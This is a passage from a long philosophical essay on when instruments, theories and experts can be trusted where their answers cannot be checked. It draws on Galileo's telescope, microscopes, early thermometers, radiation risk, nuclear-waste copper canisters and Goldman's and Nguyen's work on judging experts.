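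That is hard to reconcile with the threshold in the table, which would mean no increase in that range. The workers weren't assigned their doses at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Smoking is the obvious candidate, but leaving out lung cancer made only a modest difference. A threshold at a much lower dose remains possible. At 52% per gray, a hundredth of a gray would raise the death rate by about half a per cent, which even a study of this size couldn't detect. Regulators still have to extrapolate to doses that low, though over a shorter range than they would without the data on these workers.

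In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called the model flawed and told the commission to reconsider both the model and a rule based on it, which requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The order also told the commission to consider fixed limits instead and to issue final rules by November 2026. Choosing a fixed limit would still require extrapolation, because whoever sets it has to judge how much harm, if any, occurs below it.

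### What an explanation can miss

An explanation lets people replace a test they can't run with several that they can, as engineers did when they calculated the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. But the list of possible failures may be incomplete, as Weinberg warned. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in November 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, although its designers had allowed for the steady push of a much stronger wind. They hadn't considered that wind could make the deck twist and that the twisting deck could then take more and more energy from the wind, so more accurate figures for the steady push wouldn't have helped. TeGenero's comparison of receptors was also incomplete, because it was correct about the receptors but left out which cells carry them.

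The theory behind an explanation may also hold only within the range where people have tested it. Astronomers checked Newton's theory of gravity against the planets very successfully for two centuries. The main exception was Mercury, whose orbit shifts by 43 seconds of arc (about an eightieth of a degree) more per century than the theory predicts. Einstein's theory explained the shift in 1915. The error is tiny at Mercury's distance from the Sun, but near a black hole Newton's theory fails completely. Astronomers had at least a small sign of trouble at the edge of the tested range, while the chemist melting bismuth at ordinary pressure would have had none.

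Scientists have disputed even the chemistry of copper. In 2007 researchers in Stockholm reported that copper corrodes in pure water without oxygen, contrary to the standard account. Most later experiments failed to confirm this, but in 2018 a Swedish court asked for more evidence about the canisters before the government decided whether to approve a repository of the same design. The government approved it in 2022.

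At Littleham Cove in Devon, thin sheets of natural copper have lain in mudstone for more than 170 million years, and much of the metal is still there. The sheets alone are weak evidence that copper lasts, because any copper that corroded away can't be found. They become more useful once chemists know what makes copper corrode, because geologists can then check whether the water in the mudstone contained as much sulphide and salt as the water that will surround Posiva's canisters.

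## When may a method that works where it can be checked be trusted where it cannot?

Chemists can explain why copper should last far longer than any experiment on it. Galileo, by contrast, knew how to make a telescope but understood little of why it worked. In January 1610 he pointed one at Jupiter and saw points of light beside the planet, which he took to be moons. Nobody could go closer to check, so his contemporaries had to decide whether the lights were really in the sky or were produced by the telescope.

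### From Venice to Jupiter

Galileo began by pointing his telescope at things his critics could check. Physics Today's *Galileo demonstrates his first telescope* (2015) dates his demonstration for the rulers of Venice to 25 August 1609. Anyone who looked at a distant building through the telescope could then walk up to it and see the same details with the naked eye. After such trials, nobody worried that the telescope might fail elsewhere on Earth, such as in London. But its reliability for observing the sky was still in question, because most scholars followed Aristotle in thinking that the heavens were made of a special, unchanging substance with its own physics.

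Some people who tried the telescope on the sky thought it failed there. According to Museo Galileo's *Martin Horky*, Horky and the astronomer Antonio Magini attended a demonstration in Bologna in 1610 and dismissed Jupiter's moons as an optical illusion. Horky wrote to Johannes Kepler that the instrument worked wonderfully on earth but was deceptive in the sky, where some single stars looked double. In a letter to Kepler that summer, reproduced in Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*, Galileo complained that many people in five Italian cities had seen the moons but were still undecided.

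The philosopher Philip Kitcher reconstructed Galileo's defence of the telescope in *Real Realism* (2001). Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, divides it into two main parts. Galileo first showed that the telescope was reliable at the limits of eyesight, which vary from person to person. Most people can see six stars in the Pleiades, but someone with very sharp eyes may see ten. A person with ordinary sight can therefore test a telescope on the sky by checking whether she finds the stars that her sharp-eyed friend has already counted. Galileo then argued against the supposed difference between the earth and the heavens by pointing to changes in the sky, such as sunspots that form and fade.

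Galileo also gave telescopes to other observers, whose reports increasingly agreed. The leading Jesuit astronomer, Christoph Clavius, was sceptical at first. The Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope* says that Clavius began to change his mind after Galileo sent him instructions for using a telescope.

But people who agreed on what the telescope showed still disagreed about the moon itself. Clavius accepted that the moon looked rough through the telescope, but thought it more likely that the surface was smooth and some parts were denser than others. Another opponent, Ludovico delle Colombe, proposed a rugged core inside a smooth ball of perfectly clear crystal. Galileo replied that he could just as well claim there were enormous crystal mountains on the outside, since nobody would be able to see those either. Tests on buildings and stars had shown that the telescope gave a faithful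 view, but it took further argument to decide whether the moon's mountains were on its surface or enclosed in invisible crystal.

### Three premises

Kitcher called the general form of Galileo's argument the Galilean strategy. Magnus sets it out for any method, and with his own addition it has three premises:

1. The method gives correct answers up to and along the boundary between matters that we can check without it and matters that we can't.
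2. The prevailing reasons for thinking that the boundary might affect the method's reliability are mistaken.
3. There is some significant positive reason to think that the method's success on matters we can check extends to matters we can't.

The conclusion is that the method also gives correct answers where they cannot be checked. The argument is still inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all three premises are true.

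Magnus added the third premise because philosophers disagree about who has the burden of proof. Kitcher treats the boundary as irrelevant until somebody shows that it matters, just as Galileo's contemporaries ignored the difference between Venice and London. Magnus replies that Galileo's contemporaries had positive reasons to ignore it, since travellers had never noticed light behaving differently in another city. Kitcher also says that we should use our best overall view of the world to judge how far a method can be trusted, but his opponents hold a different overall view.

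Magnus's stricter version seems right for anyone who has to rely on the answer, because the second premise is easiest to satisfy when people know least. TeGenero knew of no reason why an antibody that monkeys tolerated would make people critically ill, but only because nobody had yet found the difference between monkey and human T cells.

Magnus thinks the positive reason to trust an instrument where it can't be checked can be quite ordinary. A telescope is the same object, used in the same way, whether someone points it at a building or at Jupiter. That is some evidence, because it suggests that the same process is at work inside the telescope both times. But the same object can sometimes run different processes, as Volkswagens did in emissions tests and on the road.

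### A tree and its reflection

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, doubts that such arguments oblige anyone to believe what an instrument appears to show. Someone who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree and work out how the tree, the reflection and her own position are related, which entitles her to call the reflection a picture of the tree. If she sees a paramecium, a single-celled creature, through a microscope, she has no separate view of it to compare with the image, so she is postulating that the two match rather than checking.

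Van Fraassen compares microscope images to rainbows. A rainbow isn't a private hallucination, because cameras record it and it always appears at the same angle to the sun. But there is no coloured arch in the air, and two people standing apart see it in different places. He admits that we can consistently think of a microscope image, unlike a rainbow, as a picture of a real thing, but he claims that we don't have to think of it that way. He points out that experiments once seemed to show that matter consists of tiny individual particles, but in later physics even the number of particles can depend on the observer's frame of reference.

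This caution belongs to van Fraassen's wider view, constructive empiricism, which holds that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only that it is right about what people can observe (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructive Empiricism*). Votsis (2025), in *Grounded empiricism*, notes that van Fraassen has for some time defended this view only as coherent, and that he accepts that the opposing view is coherent too.

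Van Fraassen's boundary is between what people could observe and what they couldn't, which differs slightly from the boundary between testable and untestable cases. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable because an astronaut could go there and see them, though nobody could make that trip in 1610. The state of Posiva's copper in 100,000 years is observable in the same sense. His objection still applies to untestable cases as well as unobservable ones. Anyone who relies on an answer she can't check is postulating that it matches the facts, and the Galilean strategy can only give her reasons to postulate this.

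Norton rejects the special status that van Fraassen gives to the senses. In *Experience Generalized* (2025), he argues that we trust our eyes because a continuous physical process connects them to the things we see. An instrument can provide such a connection too, often a better one, since eyes are prone to illusions. But we still need to know whether a particular instrument distorts what it detects. One way to find out is to use it on something whose appearance we already know.

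### Shrinking a grid

In *Microscopes*, Hacking describes how manufacturers make the tiny metal grids on which biologists mount specimens. They draw a large grid in ink, with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible, but the same squares and letters appear under a microscope. Hacking concludes that the microscope shows the grid correctly, because people made the grid with that pattern.

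Magnus turns this into a test of the first premise, using a series of grids that range from one anybody can read to one too small for even the sharpest eyes. The microscope gives the right answer for every grid that people can read unaided, and nothing about the optics changes suddenly at the next size down.

A metal grid, however, is easier to observe under a microscope than a living cell. Cells are mostly transparent, so biologists often have to stain them, which can damage a cell and create structures that weren't there before. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat refused to have a microscope in his laboratory, which Hacking thinks was sensible given how badly the lenses of the time blurred and coloured the image. Scientists were still debating in the 1860s whether the globules they saw in living material were real, and the globules turned out to be artefacts of the microscope.

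Hacking's first experience in a laboratory shows how biologists now settle such questions. An electron microscope had revealed small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that the instrument was producing them. He mounted slices of platelet on a lettered grid, photographed them with the electron microscope, then examined the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which detects light re-emitted by a stained specimen. The dots appeared in exactly the same places under both microscopes, and within five minutes Skaer knew that the electron microscope was not producing them.

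This was good evidence because the two microscopes depend on almost unrelated physics, so they were unlikely to produce the same false dots. Two microscopes of the same design might well have produced them, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

The comparison also shows how one trusted instrument can support another. Van Fraassen says he doesn't much mind if people believe what they see through a light microscope, as long as they stay agnostic about the electron microscope. Magnus replies that this concession is hard to limit to the light microscope. Both instruments can examine the same things down to the light microscope's limit, usually about 200 nanometres, or a five-thousandth of a millimetre. If they agree down to that limit, and nobody has a good reason to expect the electron microscope to become unreliable just below it, the Galilean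 strategy applies again, with the light microscope replacing the naked eye as the trusted check.

### Thermometers that freeze or melt

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how scientists measured temperatures beyond the reach of their thermometers. According to NYU's lecture slides on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, Chang holds that a new method should agree with the old one wherever both work and fit whatever people already know about the new range.

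Sometime between 1733 and 1743, the explorer Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F in Siberia with a mercury thermometer. Mercury freezes at about −38°F and shrinks sharply as it does, so the process inside the tube had changed. As far as Gmelin could tell, though, he had met all the conditions of the Galilean strategy. Mercury thermometers worked well at ordinary winter temperatures, he knew of no reason to expect trouble at lower ones, and he was using the same metal in the same glass tube.

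Thomas Hutchins found a way round this at Fort Albany, Canada, in 1781–82. He stood a mercury thermometer in a cylinder of mercury and let both cool. The outer mercury froze first, so he could read its freezing point, about −40°F, while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid. To measure lower temperatures, scientists needed instruments that didn't depend on mercury. In 1837 Claude Pouillet checked a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, against an air thermometer. The thermocouple gave mercury's freezing point as −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The modern figure is −38.8°C, so all seven readings were more than a degree too low. Their close agreement was good evidence that the temperature was roughly right, but it made the result look more precise than it was.

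High temperatures caused much larger errors. In 1782 the potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring the heat of a kiln by how much small pieces of clay shrank in it. As the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023) explains, he slid each piece into a tapering brass gauge and read off the temperature where it stuck. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which overlapped with the mercury thermometer at the lower end and with his clay at the upper end. He concluded that his zero was about 1,077°F and that each of his degrees was worth 130°F. Cast iron melted at 130 on his scale, so its melting point was

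1,077 + 130 × 130 = 17,977°F

The modern figure is about 2,100 to 2,190°F. Silver melted at 28 on Wedgwood's scale, so his comparison could have covered only the lowest part of the range, and an error in the conversion there grew with every further degree. The clay readings were also unreliable. They put silver's melting point slightly above copper's, although silver melts about 220°F below copper. He could have discovered this mistake without a thermometer by heating the two metals in one furnace and watching which melted first.

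Wedgwood's critics measured temperature by other means, such as the expansion of platinum, the time a hot object took to cool and the amount of ice it melted. Chang argues that each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed. The agreement was rough, with estimates of cast iron's melting point ranging from 1,601 to 3,479°F, but it is hard to see why such different methods would all be wrong by about 15,000 degrees in the same direction.

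### Errors along a chain

Suppose scientists extend a measurement in ten steps, calibrating each new instrument against the previous one, and each calibration makes the scale 2% too large. The last instrument's readings are then too large by a factor of

1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22

If each instrument in a chain reads 2% higher than the one before it, the error after ten steps is 22%. If the errors were equally likely to go either way, they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be about 2% × √10, or 6%. Comparing each instrument with the one before it won't reveal the total error. Somebody has to measure the same thing by a method that doesn't depend on the chain.

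A step can also fail completely, as Gmelin's did. If each step independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 86% for three steps and about 60% for ten.

Astronomers use Cepheids, which are pulsating stars, to measure distances to other galaxies. In 1952 Walter Baade announced that they had been treating two kinds of pulsating star as one. Correcting the mistake roughly doubled their estimates of these distances, including estimates from other methods that had been calibrated with Cepheids. Independent evidence had already pointed to a problem, because the old distances implied that the universe was younger than the oldest rocks on Earth.

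### From success to truth

Kitcher wanted the Galilean strategy to support scientific theories as well as instruments. People often form theories about things they only see later. Someone who finds grey hairs on the kitchen floor and cheese missing, for example, may suspect a mouse, set a trap and then see the mouse. Kitcher argues that theories which succeed in such cases usually turn out to be true. He concludes that we can trust the inference from success to truth where we can check it, and he extends it to theories about things nobody can observe.

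He counts a theory's success only if the theory guides predictions or actions across a wide range of cases, in tasks where mistakes would show, and doesn't succeed because its errors cancel out. This excludes Magnus's example of a smoker who quits because he believes evil aliens will otherwise punish him.

Magnus still rejects the extension, because he finds no support for the third premise. A telescope is one object in both uses, but successful theories "are not made of anything at all". A theory about a mouse and a theory about electrons may succeed for different reasons, so we would need an argument for treating successful theories as a single kind. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, for example, implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow, which experimenters then found. But in Fresnel's theory light was a vibration in an ether filling all of space, and physicists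 later abandoned the ether. Kitcher could reply that the part about waves was true and explains the success. That may be right, but the true part is much easier to pick out now than it was in Fresnel's time.

In *Justifying scientific beliefs*, Ghins also accepts the Galilean strategy for instruments, but would never extend it to properties unlike anything we can perceive, such as the spin of a particle. This seems too strict. Hospital MRI scanners work by manipulating the spin of hydrogen nuclei, and surgeons can compare the resulting images with what they find when they operate. This comparison provides the same kind of overlap as Hacking's grids, though it doesn't prove everything physicists say about spin.

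We can turn Magnus's three premises into a test for any source, including an expert or an AI model. Has it given correct answers up to the limit of what we can check, and not only on easier questions? Are the known reasons to expect it to fail beyond that limit mistaken? Is there a positive reason to think that whatever made it right on the questions we can check still operates on those we can't?

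## Can answers that were checked vouch for an expert's answers that cannot be?

Anyone who doubted what Galileo's telescope showed of a distant building could walk over and look. Someone who consults a doctor or an engineer can rarely check the answer like this, because she is asking about things she can't judge for herself. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers a harder version, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which to believe.

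Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the arguments each expert offers, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records. To show how much interests can matter, he cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence, but they look unusable, because checking an expert's past answers would seem to require the knowledge the novice lacks.

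### Answers that anyone can check later

Goldman's solution is that a question only experts can answer today may later become one that anyone can answer. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A driver who doesn't know what is wrong with her car can still tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished. If someone keeps getting such questions right, a novice can conclude that this person knows something, without learning what it is.

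She also has to rule out luck. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right, so a thousand guessers will produce about one perfect record between them. Goldman points out that experts often face much longer odds. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, and a guess would hardly ever hit on the right one. (Many patients recover anyway, so the novice needs to see that treated patients recover faster than untreated ones.)

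Some useful tests don't involve statements. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen suggests handing a self-declared axe-thrower an axe and pointing to a target. Other tests apply to a whole profession. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says, but he knows that planes rarely fall out of the sky, so he trusts the profession and the licences it gives its members. He calls a subject "obvious" if it has a test whose results outsiders can understand, and "subtle" if it doesn't. Number theory is probably subtle, since to most people a good proof looks much like machine-generated nonsense.

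### Borrowed credit

Success in an obvious subject can still give us a reason to trust experts in a subtle one. Philip Kitcher described a similar practice among scientists. A scientist can judge a colleague directly, by comparing the colleague's opinions with her own, or indirectly, by relying on the opinions of other scientists whom she has already judged directly. Kitcher called the second method indirect calibration. Nguyen extends the idea to whole fields. Anybody can see that nuclear reactors work, which is a reason to trust nuclear engineers. The engineers rely on particle physics, so their success is also a reason to trust particle physicists.

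A working nuclear reactor supports the physics that its designers used, such as how neutrons split uranium nuclei, but probably not all of particle physics. It would work equally well if physicists were wrong about what happened in the first instant of the universe. Whether a visible success is a reason to trust experts on another claim depends on whether the success would still have happened if that claim were false.

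Goldman also extends credit from experts with proven records to the students they train and the colleagues they recommend. He grants that some teachers pass on their skills better than others. Agreement among experts can add support, but only if they don't simply copy one another. A guru's followers would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Suppose instead that a second expert agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 30% when the first is wrong. Her agreement then triples the odds that the first expert is right. If she agreed 90% of the time in both cases, her agreement would leave the odds unchanged.

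Experts who copy a mistake will eventually face embarrassment if their answers can be checked. They never face it on an untestable question, so their agreement there deserves less weight unless they reached it independently.

Copying can do harm even when everyone's record is public and accurate. Huang's *Track Records* simulates scientists trying to work out how often a coin lands heads. Each tosses it once a round, and all can see how well the others have predicted past tosses. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds, scientists who also listened to the colleagues with the best records ended up less accurate, on average, than scientists who used only their own tosses. Early records were mostly luck, so the lucky scientists attracted followers and spread their mistakes. Everyone's opinions then became so similar that it was hard to tell better scientists from worse ones by their records. Accuracy improved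 greatly when the scientists ignored each other's records for the first 50 tosses. Real scientists, unlike the simulated ones, can also argue about their reasons, but the warning about short records seems sound.

### One expert, several skills

If an expert's record is long, genuine and not due to luck, Magnus's three premises apply to her as they do to a telescope. The third is usually the weak one for people. Here it requires a positive reason to think that the same skill produces both her checked and her unchecked answers. A telescope uses the same lenses wherever it points, but a person has many skills and can move from a tested one to an untested one without noticing.

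Levy (2024) gives the example of a car mechanic in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. If a car's new brake pads work well, that is evidence that the mechanic is good at replacing brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. There are good reasons to treat his skill at replacing pads separately from his judgment about when they need it. If he fits pads badly, the customer comes back to complain and he learns from the mistake, but if he replaces pads that were still good, the customer drives away happy and he learns nothing. He also loses money when he fits pads badly and earns it when he replaces them unnecessarily.

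Sometimes an expert's answer determines whether anybody checks it. Suppose a radiologist reports tumours on 100 scans out of 1,000, and surgeons find tumours in 95 of those patients. Her 95% success rate covers only the scans on which she reported a tumour. Nobody operates on the other 900 patients, some of whom may have tumours that she missed. The hospital would have to follow those patients for several years to find out.

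A laboratory that tests drinking water can offer better evidence. An inspector adds a known amount of lead to a few bottles and mixes them with ordinary samples, so the staff can't tell which are which and must use the same procedure on all of them. If they measure the inspector's bottles correctly, that is good evidence that they also measured the ordinary samples correctly, even though nobody knows the right answers for those. The test works because the inspector can prepare a bottle that resembles the others in every way that matters. It is much harder to imagine a question with a known answer that a nuclear regulator couldn't distinguish from a question about the year 90,000.

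The doubt about skill limits how much even a perfect record can show, just as doubt about untested machines did. Suppose a client thinks there is a 60% chance that the same skill produces both sorts of answer, and that otherwise the expert is merely guessing between yes and no. If the expert gets 99% of checked questions right, the client's confidence in an unchecked answer should be

0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79

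That is still much better than a coin toss, but only a good reason to think the skill carries over could raise it much further.

### Which past answers count?

An expert's track record depends on which of her answers we count. Suppose a doctor has made 1,000 diagnoses that later events confirmed or refuted, and 950 were right. Forty of the diagnoses were of tropical diseases, and 28 of those were right. Two were of the disease she now thinks a patient has, and both were right. Her success rate is 95% in medicine, 70% in tropical medicine and 100% for this disease.

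Each figure is correct, but each supports a different conclusion about the patient. The narrowest group most closely resembles the new case, but two successes are very little evidence. Based on them alone, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next diagnosis is right at 75%. The widest group has plenty of cases, but most are irrelevant. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. A sensible person uses the narrowest group that still has enough cases, and adjusts for what she knows about how doctors make such diagnoses. Huang mentions similar choices in business, such as whether a company's success at making electric cars is evidence that it can make electric helicopters.

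An expert's track record includes only answers that somebody could check, so any group of answers drawn from it leaves out untestable questions. Anyone who groups those answers with one that can't be checked is assuming that this difference doesn't matter.

People who group questions too widely may trust experts on subjects those experts know little about. Ballantyne (2019) calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment outside their own field. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, Ballantyne and Dunning give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. When studies failed to find those benefits, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science, according to a passage of Ballantyne's quoted in *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty*. Although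 vitamin C is a chemical, finding out whether large doses keep people healthy takes clinical trials, which call for different skills from the chemistry in which Pauling had a superb record.

Trespassers can sometimes defend themselves by showing that they have the relevant skills and evidence. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think this defence is available more often than most philosophers have recognised, but add that a trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a fair question, especially about untestable matters such as how copper will behave in 100,000 years. Predicting this involves chemistry, geology and the study of past climates, and nobody in those fields has a record of predictions over such a period. Every expert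 on the question is to some extent a trespasser, so whether a particular skill carries over matters more than the boundaries between university departments.

Grouping would be much easier if some people were better at being right about everything. Scott Alexander (2015), in *The General Factor Of Correctness*, asks whether they are. Most archaeologists once rejected the idea that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, but later evidence supported it. Should we trust economists more if they accepted the idea while it was unpopular?

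Alexander sees several ways that people's checked answers could misleadingly seem to support trusting their unchecked ones. People who always follow the experts will be right about most things, but nobody learns anything new by copying them, so he would score people only on questions where they disagree with the experts. A high score might still reflect only intelligence or education. Right answers might also seem to go together only because some people are wrong about nearly everything, which wouldn't reveal any difference among sensible people. Finally, some people may just be better at judging how sure to be.

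Alexander's own data suggest at most a weak general ability. In a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong, people who judged their own certainty well were slightly more likely to believe in global warming, with a correlation of 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation between people. He found the success of a small group of amateur forecasters more intriguing, but they had only answered questions about international affairs. Believing in early Americans is probably a tiny point in an economist's favour, and much less useful than a record in economics.

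### Subjects with no outside test

In some subjects, outsiders may be unable to judge anyone's track record. Nguyen calls a subject a cognitive island if it is subtle and isn't linked to any subject with an outside test. His likeliest examples are morality and the appreciation of art. A person with poor moral judgment won't recognise a wise adviser's advice as good. And morality has no equivalent of a nuclear reactor, which would visibly fail if the theory behind it were wrong.

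Other subjects may be islands temporarily. The philosopher Elijah Millgram suggests that the mortgage crash happened partly because outsiders found high finance hard to check. Nguyen calls such a subject a cognitive swamp. The crash was a test whose result anyone could see, but it came after people had lost their money.

In Nguyen's account, Michael Cholbi concluded that even if moral experts exist, nobody can make use of them. Only people who lack moral expertise need a moral expert, and they can't recognise one. Other moral experts could, but they don't need the help.

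Nguyen replies that expertise comes in degrees. A trained musician can recognise another good musician and still want advice about which albums to buy. Nguyen also describes a man whose moral judgment is generally sound, but who knows that he often fails to see when a joke or costume is racially insensitive. The man trusts his friend Jed's judgment of such jokes and costumes because Jed has good judgment on all the matters they can both assess.

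This seems right, and people make the same inference about experts of any kind. Jed's record on shared questions supports his judgment on a question his friend can't assess, provided that both come from the same moral sensibility. Nguyen thinks the example is plausible because morality isn't divided into unrelated parts. But a friend who is thoughtful about honesty may still be obtuse about race, so the inference is far from certain.

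Even people who can find good advisers may not be able to convince anyone else that those advisers are good. Sarah McGrath, whom Nguyen quotes, observes that there is no moral counterpart of an eye exam, which would show "whose moral vision is askew". An eye exam settles arguments because someone who can't read the bottom line of the chart can walk up to it and see what the letters are. Two people who disagree about euthanasia have no similar way to check who is right. Each will choose advisers whose judgment seems sound to her, and the advisers will probably disagree as well.

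Nguyen mainly worries that people with bad judgment will choose bad advisers, take the advisers' agreement as confirmation and become more confident in their mistakes. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. For example, a racist who conscientiously seeks advice from the people he most respects will consult other racists.

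A little arithmetic shows where the danger begins. Suppose that moral questions have yes-or-no answers, that a person gets a share *a* of them right and her adviser a share *b*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of questions on which they agree is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If a person is right 80% of the time, she will agree with an adviser who is right 90% of the time on 74% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on only 56%. Choosing the adviser who agrees with her more therefore leads her to someone better than herself. But if she is right only 30% of the time, she will agree with the 90% adviser on 34% of questions, and with one who is right just 20% of the time on 62%, so the same method leads her to someone worse than herself. The method helps people who are right more than half the time and harms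 those who are right less often, but people can't tell from their own judgments which group they are in. Shared upbringing makes agreement even less reliable as a guide, because people with the same prejudices agree even when they are wrong.

People without moral expertise can still partly check experts' moral judgments, because the right answer to a moral question can't depend on which of two examples somebody reads first. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order of the examples affected professional philosophers' moral judgments, as it did other people's. An outsider can see from this that some of the philosophers' verdicts are unreliable, without knowing which verdicts are correct. But passing the check doesn't show that someone's verdicts are correct, because a fanatic may be perfectly consistent.

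### Do novices only extend the trust they already have?

Levy doubts that novices can use Goldman's evidence even in ordinary scientific disputes. A well-prepared debater will usually seem more convincing than a real expert who isn't used to debating. Both sides can often produce people with impressive credentials, and each accuses the other of having been bought. If one side points to a scientific consensus, the other calls it groupthink. To judge that accusation, a novice would need to know how much scientists in the field should rely on one another, which itself takes expertise in the field.

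Track records may not help a novice choose between rival experts, because the experts may still disagree years later about who was right. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harms of lockdowns, including the health effects of an economic slump. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, but there is also evidence that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions.

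Levy concludes that people use Goldman's evidence only to extend trust they already have. For example, someone who trusts well-known universities will trust a professor from one of them, but someone who thinks those universities are corrupt will not. Both use credentials in the same way, so telling them to check credentials more carefully won't help.

This argument is persuasive about the disputes Levy discusses, but those are an unusual selection. As he says, disputes tend not to persist when everybody can easily see who has been right, so the ones still going are mostly those that track records couldn't settle. A person who watches the predicted eclipse from a street in Santa Fe has tested the astronomers herself, as Goldman claimed, so her trust in them doesn't depend on a university. Levy's argument is stronger for untestable questions. There, even a novice who has checked an expert's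 record herself must extend her trust to a new sort of answer, and she may need expert knowledge to judge whether that is justified.

Levy would rather improve the environment in which people choose whom to trust. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, governments and trade associations found other ways to vouch for the quality of goods. He hopes new institutions could make reliable experts easier to notice than charlatans. But an institution that vouched for experts on untestable questions could not check their answers the way inspectors could check flour for chalk, so it would have to rely on the same kinds of evidence as everyone else.

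### Weinberg's tribunal

Weinberg proposed a different procedure for the questions he called trans-scientific. He wrote that a scientist's opinions on them don't carry the same weight as opinions based on rigorous evidence. He wanted scientists to settle what they could by experiment and mutual criticism. If a factual question remained, experts on opposing sides would argue it before a body with the power to decide, and face cross-examination. His model was the American licensing board that held hearings before anyone could build a nuclear reactor.

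He illustrated the division with the safety rods that shut a reactor down. All the experts agreed that if every rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, there would be a catastrophe unless the operators had taken other precautions. They disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once, and no affordable experiment could settle the question.

It is reasonable to give the experts less weight on the second question, and the 79% in the earlier example shows roughly what that could mean. They still deserve more weight than other people, because an engineer who has seen many rods jam knows things that bear on whether they could all jam together. Weinberg wanted scientists to bring that knowledge to the debate.

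Weinberg's best argument for hearings is that they make experts say where their evidence stops. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin disagreed with most nuclear scientists about low doses of radiation, and neither side was quite willing to admit that science couldn't settle the matter. Scientists with a reputation to protect find this hard to admit, but a persistent questioner can make them do it. He also thought that public argument had made American reactors safer. Soviet engineers, who faced much less of it, had until recently built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells.

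He also saw some of the drawbacks. Remote dangers seem more likely the more people discuss them, and the lawyer Harold Green had argued that representatives of the public are usually less well informed than the company applying for a licence. Mazur (1981) adds that opponents may find it useful to phrase factual claims in ways that are hard to evaluate. Levy's point about polished debaters also applies to any hearing that rewards a quick answer.

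Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes a trial in which the jury believed less qualified witnesses over an expert. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a Texas prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, which under Texas law required an act that could have killed the guard. Saliva doesn't transmit HIV. A professor who ran a virology laboratory and directed research on HIV testified for the defence that nobody had ever shown that saliva could transmit the virus. The prosecution's witnesses included a psychologist with no medical training and an orthopaedic surgeon who had begun researching AIDS on her own. Both said that a person could catch the virus from being spat on. The jury convicted Weeks, and an appeals court upheld the verdict because the jury had believed the witnesses who said that saliva could transmit the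 virus.

Satta still thinks that judges and jurors can often spot serious trespassing from a witness's credentials and track record. Those would have been enough to spot it in this trial, since only one of the three witnesses just described had worked on the virus.

Weinberg could reply that how HIV spreads is a scientific question, which a court should never have tried to settle by argument. But somebody has to decide which questions are scientific, and that decision can be disputed too. Another prosecution witness, a specialist in infectious diseases, told the jury that the medical community was uncertain whether saliva could transmit HIV. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where science ends, but admitted that they often disagree about it.

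A tribunal is probably most useful for questioning experts about their records: which of their claims have been tested, under what conditions, and how the present question differs. Jurors can follow most of that without training. A tribunal is probably less useful for deciding an untestable question, because it has no track record on such questions either. Even if a licensing board holds fair hearings for decades, nobody will be able to compare its rulings on one-in-ten-million accidents with how often those accidents happen.

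## What do studies of expert judgement find?

Researchers can find out which experts tend to be right on questions whose answers become known, and whether people who do well on near or easy questions also do well on distant or difficult ones. Nobody can measure how well experts answer untestable questions.

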